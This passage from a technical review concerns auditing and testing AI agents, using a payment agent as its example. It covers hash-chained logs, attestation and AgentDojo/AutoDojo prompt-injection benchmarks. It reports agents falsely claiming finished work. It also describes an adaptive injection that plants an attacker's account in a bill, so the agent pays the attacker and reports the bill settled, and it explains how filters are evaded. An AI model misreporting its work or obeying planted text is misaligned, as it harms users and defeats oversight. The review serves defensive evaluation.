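It also matters who wrote each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment and comes from a separate authorization server, and that server's log contains no such approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. For the payment, the investigator should look for the approval in the authorization server's log and for the transfer in the bank's records, because the agent cannot write to either.

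### What can be traced

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. The table follows the survey's categories, from the model's input to the final effect.

| What is traced | In the payment run | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and inputs | The user's request and the policy | Few formats record them together with everything below |
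| Stated reasoning | The agent's explanation of its choice | It may not match what produced the choice |
| Retrieved text | The invoice email | Benchmarks mostly test whether sources support an answer, not whether they shaped an action |
| Memory | A note about the supplier | Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a note can be traced to its source |
| Tool calls | The lookup and the transfer | A log contains the arguments but not what influenced them |
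| Messages between agents | The delegated task | Finding the agent responsible takes replay or judgement |
| Effects outside the agent | The change in the bank balance | No benchmark scores whether the records help to repair the damage |

The survey distinguishes links that are recorded directly, links that are inferred, and links that the agent reports. The harness can log directly that `read_inbox` returned a certain email. An investigator has to infer that the email determined the payee, and can test this by replaying the run with a different account number in the email. The agent's statement that it took the number from the supplier register is the weakest kind of link, because it may be false. More detailed logging does not turn an inference into a direct record, so Wang and colleagues advise spending money on the ability to replay runs before spending it on logging every token.

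In 120 runs with planted faults, Shah and Kathrotia's full records identified the step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time. This fell to 48.3% without the links from each text to its sources, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls.

Wang and colleagues found no report of protection against later alteration in the recording systems they reviewed. A log is of little use in a dispute with its owner if the owner can edit it undetected. The review may have missed reports of such protection, because its collection grew from fifteen chosen works and no second person coded the works independently.

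### A chain of hashes

A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each record *e*ᵢ is stored with a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here ‖ means joining the two, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The wrongly paid invoice might leave these three records.

| Record | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` returns an invoice with an account ending in 82 | *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
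| 2 | The monitor allows a payment to that account without an approval | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| 3 | `send_money` pays €3,000 to the account | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

Suppose an employee later adds the finance director's approval to record 2. The altered record no longer produces *h*₂, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break. If the employee replaces *h*₂ as well, the break moves to record 3, whose hash depended on the old value. But the employee can also recompute *h*₃, and then the chain is consistent again. Deleting the last record leaves no break either. An auditor can detect these two changes only with a copy of *h*₃ that the employee could not alter.

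### Signatures, outside copies and trusted hardware

If the harness signs each record with a private key, an employee without the key cannot forge a replacement. But the company normally holds that key and could sign a new chain of invented events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept in the operator's own systems still requires trusting the operator.

According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), an auditor can detect a complete rewrite of the log only by comparing it with an outside copy of the latest hash. The copy proves that the earlier records existed in this form when the company handed it over. An attacker who takes over the harness can still write false records from then on and rewrite any records made since the last copy. More frequent copies leave fewer records open to rewriting.

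Bindschaedler and colleagues build a Merkle tree by hashing a batch of records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one 32-byte value remains. To prove that one of *N* records was in the batch, the company reveals that record and about log₂ *N* hashes, without handing over the other records. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

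The 32-byte value can go to a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who agree on one in advance. A blockchain is useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. In the researchers' test, it cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms.

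Trusted hardware can provide evidence about the program that wrote the log. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The hardware hashes the program loaded there and issues an attestation, which is a signed statement containing the hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that a verifier can use the attestation to confirm which program is running without inspecting the machine. The company could use an attestation to prove to the bank that the payee check was running.

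*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is harmless. Somebody still has to audit the source and confirm that it compiles to a program with the attested hash. An attested harness also provides no evidence about a model on a provider's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs of computation and repeated execution by several parties, and concludes that none is sufficient for agents that use a model through an API.

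### Authenticated prompts and context

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) use signatures and hash chains to block actions before they happen. Their design has two components.

An authenticated prompt is a signed instruction that carries a policy and a link to the prompt it came from. When the agent derives a new prompt, such as "look up the supplier" from "pay this invoice", the permissions can only shrink:

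*A*_child = *A*_parent ∩ *A*_tool ∩ *A*_org

*D*_child = *D*_parent ∪ *D*_tool ∪ *D*_org

*A* is the set of allowed resources and *D* the set of denied ones. The child may use only what the parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and it may not use anything that any of them denies.

An authenticated context is the agent's working record, bound to one user or agent. Each signed call is added to a hash chain along with its result, and a sequence number prevents anyone from reusing an old request. The context can also hold proof that a step succeeded, so a payment could require proof that an earlier register lookup succeeded.

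Four theorems about the policies state that permissions never grow along a chain of prompts, a denial applies to every later prompt, the chain has a maximum length, and no later prompt can reach a resource that the first one denied. The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the set operations and from a check that rejects chains over the maximum length. The proofs assume that the attacker cannot break the cryptography, take over the registry of agents or alter the model provider's outputs.

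The theorems don't guarantee that a permitted action is right. If the policy allows payments to any account, the agent can still pay the thief, and the chain will correctly record that the account number arrived by email. The fourth theorem covers only denied resources, although Rajagopalan and Rao also present it as protection against sequences of harmless-looking calls. Three permitted instalments of €4,000 would pass unless the policy also limited their total.

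The paper reports 100% detection across six categories of attack, with no false positives, but leaves out the full evaluation details. Detection of reworded attacks relies partly on a model's score, which the paper classes as advisory. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends, so independent tests would be especially useful.

### Proof that the work was done

An agent can also make a false report, such as telling the user that it has paid an invoice when the bank has rejected the transfer. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the harness should demand proof of completed work as well as block dangerous actions. The harness would accept a task as finished only when ordinary code has checked the required evidence against something outside the model. For the payment, the evidence could be a bank record with the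 right payee and amount.

Their case rests partly on 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, collected from research papers, security disclosures, news reports and incident databases. They judged whether a layered harness could have stopped each one, and classed 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident, involving Meta's CICERO, was mainly a problem with the system's internal goals. These judgements assume a well-built harness, and public incidents are not a random sample, so the figures do not predict how many future incidents a real harness would prevent.

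Ng and colleagues also audited false claims of completion. They selected cases that were real, dated and publicly documented, in which a system claimed that its output was correct or complete, known facts contradicted the claim, and two independent sources were available. This gave 31 cases, plus one disputed case that they marked separately. For all 32, they identified the least evidence that would have exposed the claim:

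| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | 8 |
| Capturing a log | 8 |
| Running tests | 7 |
| Human approval | 5 |
| Checking an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The audit included only cases in which the claim was false, so it cannot show how often agents make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives a better indication. Among runs in which agents had not finished a requested review, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim that the review was complete, and another 27.5% did not disclose that it was unfinished.

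The evidence has to show that the agent did what the user asked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. A rule that required only passing tests would have accepted the report.

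Ng and colleagues examined twelve agent systems and test harnesses and found that only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld, documented a gate of this kind. Most of the others recorded useful evidence but left the user to check it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that such a gate cannot undo harm. If the agent has paid a thief, checking the bank record may reveal the error, but only a check before the transfer could have prevented it.

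### What a perfect log cannot show

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never entered in it. If the agent pays through the bank's website and the harness records only tool calls, the chain will be intact but the payment will be missing from it. The investigator has to check the log against the bank statement for transfers without a record and records without a transfer. Zhao and colleagues prove, under an explicit model, that nobody can support a claim of complete logging without an independent record of this kind. *Mandato* (2026) states that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no entry has gone missing after being recorded.

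A log can also accurately record false information. If an attacker controls the lookup service, the harness will record the false account number that the service returned. An approval from the finance director's account does not show that the director read the request, or even that the director was the one who approved it.

The log also cannot show why the model acted as it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their records because it varies between providers and may contain private material. Including it would still not show why the model acted, since Wang and colleagues treat a stated reason as more model output. Replay can show that changing the email changes the payee, which is usually enough to trace the theft, but it cannot show why the model trusted the email.

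### Privacy, storage and the law

The records needed to solve the case also contain the supplier's bank details and the user's mail. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore encrypt the contents and put only their hashes in the chain. Each event has its own key, so the company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. A court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in that batch.

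An operator can delete old contents without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator erases the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions. Plain hashes poorly protect data such as account numbers, because anyone can hash likely numbers until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test guesses against without the key. But each deletion removes something an investigator might need. If the company erases the invoice email after 30 days and the supplier complains after 60, an investigator can use the log only to check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine.

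Text records take up little storage. The Agent Flight Recorder adds 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, so a run with a thousand events needs half a megabyte, not counting the contents of the events. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Audit records for agents that work through a screen need far more space, because a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

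Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues report that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside both groups.

Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding this before anyone looks at the evidence, by naming the policy version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the company could claim that every payment the agent made in March went to an account that was in the supplier register at the time. One authenticated payment to any other account would disprove the claim. If the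 register's history for one day is missing, the auditor cannot confirm the claim, no matter how good the rest of the log is.

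## Testing whether the guarantee holds

A claim about March concerns payments the agent has already made. Before the company gives an agent access to its bank account, it needs evidence about future runs, including runs that an attacker will choose. Some of that evidence can come from proofs about code, but the rest has to come from tests. Many published tests of agent defences use AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

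*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four suites of simulated tasks, each with its own tools, data, user tasks and attacker goals. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite.

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
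| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the text of a bill. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, an attack fills the placeholders that the agent will read during the task. After the run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both are ordinary code that inspects what the agent changed. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

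The separate scores matter because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. A weak model can also look safe, because it may fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

The benchmark's standard attack is a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Its wording is the same whatever defence the agent uses, so a filter that has learned to recognise such messages can bring the attack success rate close to zero without stopping any other kind of attack. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is "extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack", and designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks. Many later evaluations used only its built-in attacks.

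### What changes when the attack adapts

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced the fixed message with an automatic search. Their attacker does not know which defence the agent uses and sees only how often each planted text succeeds. The search works as follows:

1. It tries known attack texts on several user tasks that read the same document, and ranks them by their number of successes.
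2. A language model reads the ranking and suggests why some texts worked and what kind of defence is probably active.
3. The model writes a new text, usually by changing or combining earlier ones.
4. The search tests the new text and adds it to the ranking. After six rounds, it returns the best new text.

The researchers tested ten defences and five models on the 389 banking, chat and travel pairs. They left out the office-work pairs because agents had completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of them. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model.

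| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a similar classifier | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
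| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE, which checks where sensitive arguments came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard no longer had a perfect score against the adapted attack, which succeeded in 56.3% of cases on banking tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard deleted most of the fixed attack, so the agent had nothing to act on. AutoDojo instead put the attacker's account into the bill as ordinary payment details, and PIGuard let the whole bill through. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that it had settled the bill. The payment agent's monitor would have refused this transfer, because it checks the account against the supplier register regardless of how the bill is worded.

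Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to a document, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything. Only four of the 57 user tasks leave the choice to a document, so the exact gap is uncertain.

CaMeL resisted attacks best. Across all five models, attacks on it succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases and never in banking, but it completed only 26.3% to 52.6% of the users' tasks. Utility measured on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it.

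A low attack success rate may also be due to the model. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so a vendor could test a filter that does nothing on that model and still report a similarly low rate.

Real attacks could succeed more often than AutoDojo's figures suggest. Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts, so some rates in the table are lower than those of the fixed attack. A real attacker would use an old text if it worked better. For Progent and DRIFT, the researchers ran the search against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably made the attacks weaker. Doubling the search to twelve rounds raised the success rate against PIGuard to 30.8%. The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who knew how each defence worked, did much better still.

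### A test for the payment agent

A company can test its payment agent in five steps:

1. **Fix the claim.** Before anyone attacks the agent, the company writes down what must never happen, such as a payment to an account outside the supplier register. It also records the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and policy. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, show why the prompt belongs on this list. They tested six models with three system prompts that differed by a few sentences, and the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.
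2. **Attack with knowledge of the defence.** The testers get the code and the policy, and change their attacks after each failure. If they know that a supplier must have been in the register for 30 days, they can try to add a false supplier and wait 31, so the test environment needs a clock they can move forward.
3. **Attack the monitor's inputs.** The testers list everything the monitor reads, such as approvals, invoice records, lookup results and the time, and try to falsify each item.
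4. **Run honest tasks.** These should include awkward cases such as a first invoice, a supplier with a new account and an invoice the company has already partly paid.
5. **Report the results together.** The report gives attack success, utility, wrongful refusals, delay and cost for the same version of the agent, with the number of runs behind each figure.

In the second step, the testers should count the agent's actions and ignore its description of them. Cartagena and Teixeira gave models improper requests in fields such as finance and medicine. They found 219 runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final answer, even though the system prompt had told it to check that each action was authorised. The requests came from the user, so these runs were not prompt injections, but scoring only the final answer would hide a successful injection in the same way.

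The third step finds failures that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the planted line that defeated the first payee rule. Fei and colleagues ran eight adaptive attacks on their gate for compacted conversations, including old user messages replayed through files that the agent could edit. None got through, but such replayed messages did pass their version of a simpler filter that OpenAI uses in Codex. When they removed each of the gate's three checks in turn, a different attack succeeded each time. Testers of the payment agent could do the same by switching off the register check. If no attack then succeeds, their attacks were too weak to show that the check works.

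It helps to run the attacks and the honest tasks twice. In the first run, the monitor only records violations, which shows how often the model attempts a forbidden payment. In the second, the monitor blocks them, which shows what the agent does after a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking as without it, so the company should not expect blocking to reduce the number of attempts.

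Wrongful refusals need to be counted separately because utility scores can miss them. An agent may recover from a refusal and finish the task, but only after asking the user an unnecessary question.

The company has to write many of the test tasks itself because public benchmarks cover only part of what it needs to test. Most have no specific policy to enforce, and AgentDojo's simulated user never approves anything.

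### How many runs are enough

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which bounded the leak rate in the scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies to any test without failures if the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. To bring the upper bound down to *p* with 95% confidence, the test needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
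| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. A bound of 0.1% takes about 4,740 runs if one fails, compared with 2,995 if none do.

When there are failures, the failure rate can be given as a Clopper–Pearson interval, which Cartagena and Teixeira use and which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Two of the 100 attacks on TraceGrant succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. These intervals normally allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so for no failures in 80 runs the upper limit is 4.5%, rather than the 3.7% given by a one-sided 95% bound. A report should specify which calculation it uses.

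Benchmark cases are also rarely independent. AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs come from only 16 user tasks, and a defence that handles one task well will probably do so for all nine attacker's goals. A standard correction for such groups is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the size of each group, ρ is the correlation between cases in a group, and *n*_eff is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. If ρ were 0.2, the 144 pairs would be as informative as about 55 independent runs, and the bound with no failures would rise from 2.1% to 5.3%. A test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the testers have to assume a value or use more varied tasks.

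A larger sample cannot account for an attacker who adapts, because the bound applies only to further runs of the same kind as those in the test. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in all 389 cases. Even if those cases had been independent, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be 0.77%, yet AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases by changing the planted text. Thousands more runs with the fixed attack would have lowered the bound and made it more misleading. Likewise, 2,995 runs in which the payment agent resists known emails would not limit how often it obeys a new one.

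### Contracts for three stages of a run

The parts of a claim about a whole run also become checkable at different times. A May 2026 position paper by Bensalem and colleagues distinguishes three stages. Its example is a care robot that a nurse sends to visit several residents, but most of the argument applies to the payment agent too.

| Stage | When a check is possible | Care robot | Payment agent |
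|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Before the agent observes anything | The plan visits only permitted rooms | The plan pays only the invoice that the user named |
| Environment | After the agent has read the current situation, before it acts | No room is closed for a procedure | The approval is valid and the account is in the register |
| Execution | While the agent acts | The robot's arm stays within a force limit | The bank reports the right payee and amount |

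The last row fits payments loosely. Bensalem and colleagues wrote it for machines that can correct a movement while making it, but a bank's report may arrive too late to stop the transfer.

Each stage gets a contract whose guarantee holds with some probability and serves as the assumption of the next stage. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

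If the three stages hold in 99%, 98% and 97% of runs, the whole guarantee holds in at least 94%, because their failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% add up to at most 6% of runs, however the failures overlap. Strong stages cannot make up for a weak one. If the environment check held in only 75% of runs, the whole guarantee could hold in at most 75%, even if the other two stages were perfect.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that safe deployment requires three separately certified layers. They argue that a design with fewer must either judge something before the information needed to judge it exists, or contain the missing layer implicitly. Their claim that the checks need different information at different times is convincing. The conclusion about three layers depends partly on definitions, since a single program that ran all three checks at the right moments would count as three layers with hidden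 boundaries.

They discuss several objections, including that developers could train safety into the model and that a yes-or-no guarantee would be better than a probability. They think training is a useful addition but unlikely to replace contracts that somebody can certify. They agree that a yes-or-no guarantee is better where it is achievable, but think that random model outputs and imperfect sensors rule it out for a whole system. For the payment agent, 0.94 would be a poor result, since up to 60 of every 1,000 runs could fail, and the figure assumes ordinary conditions without an attacker. Code that enforces a rule about payees can provide a yes-or-no guarantee because the enforcement doesn't depend on what the model proposes.

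The other two objections are practical ones, that running three checks takes time and that a layer could satisfy its safety contract by blocking every action. Bensalem and colleagues limit the design to agents that can tolerate the delay, and their theory does not yet cover usefulness.

Their main open problem is how to estimate the three probabilities. The usual statistical bounds assume independent observations, but each step of a run depends on earlier ones, and one model may serve several layers. Existing methods handle some kinds of dependence, but not this combination. Each model update also requires new estimates. The researchers therefore call their formulas a target for certification, not certificates that are usable today. The sum above holds even when the layers are dependent, but dependent data can make the estimates that go into it wrong.

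For some agents, counting whole runs instead of steps reduces the problem, because runs that each start from a fresh copy of the same situation can be independent even though the steps within them are not. An agent with memory loses this advantage once it is deployed, since one poisoned note can affect every later run.

### What a proof covers and what only a test can cover

A proof can cover the interpreter that tracks where values came from, the monitor that applies the rules, and some properties of the compiled rules, such as whether they contradict each other. The proof holds for any email, including one nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions are true. For example, Fei and colleagues prove that the component that writes the policy receives exactly the user's authenticated messages or nothing, provided that the harness correctly identifies the user's messages when they arrive.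 They then attacked the program itself, because a proof about a design does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it.

Testing is needed to check the model, third-party tools and whether the policy matches what the company meant. Test results for the model, such as those from the scheduling trials by Pandey and colleagues, no longer apply once somebody replaces the model.

For the payment agent, the evidence could look like this.

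| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the monitor | A proof or code review showing that nothing else can use the bank credentials | A transfer on the bank statement without a decision by the monitor |
| The monitor applies the compiled rule | A proof about the monitor, and attacks on the running program | An executed payment that the rule forbids when an auditor checks it against the same records |
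| The rule matches the handbook | Example payments that someone judged without seeing the rule | A payment that the monitor allows and the finance director says the handbook forbids |
| Outsiders cannot change the register, invoices or approvals | A review of access rights, and attacks on each source | A tester with no company account who gets a false entry accepted |
| The tools do what they report | Approved versions, and comparison with the bank's own records | A payee or amount at the bank that differs from the approved call |
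| Notes and summaries gain no authority | Proofs about labels and the gate, and tests across memory and compaction | A payment to an account whose only source is an email |
| Users notice a wrong account before approving it | Trials with planted errors in approval requests | Users who approve the false accounts |
| Payment dates do not reveal the balance | Pairs of runs that differ only in the balance | Dates that change consistently with the balance |
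| The agent still does its job | Honest tasks, with intervals for utility and wrongful refusals | Results below the limits that the company set before the test |
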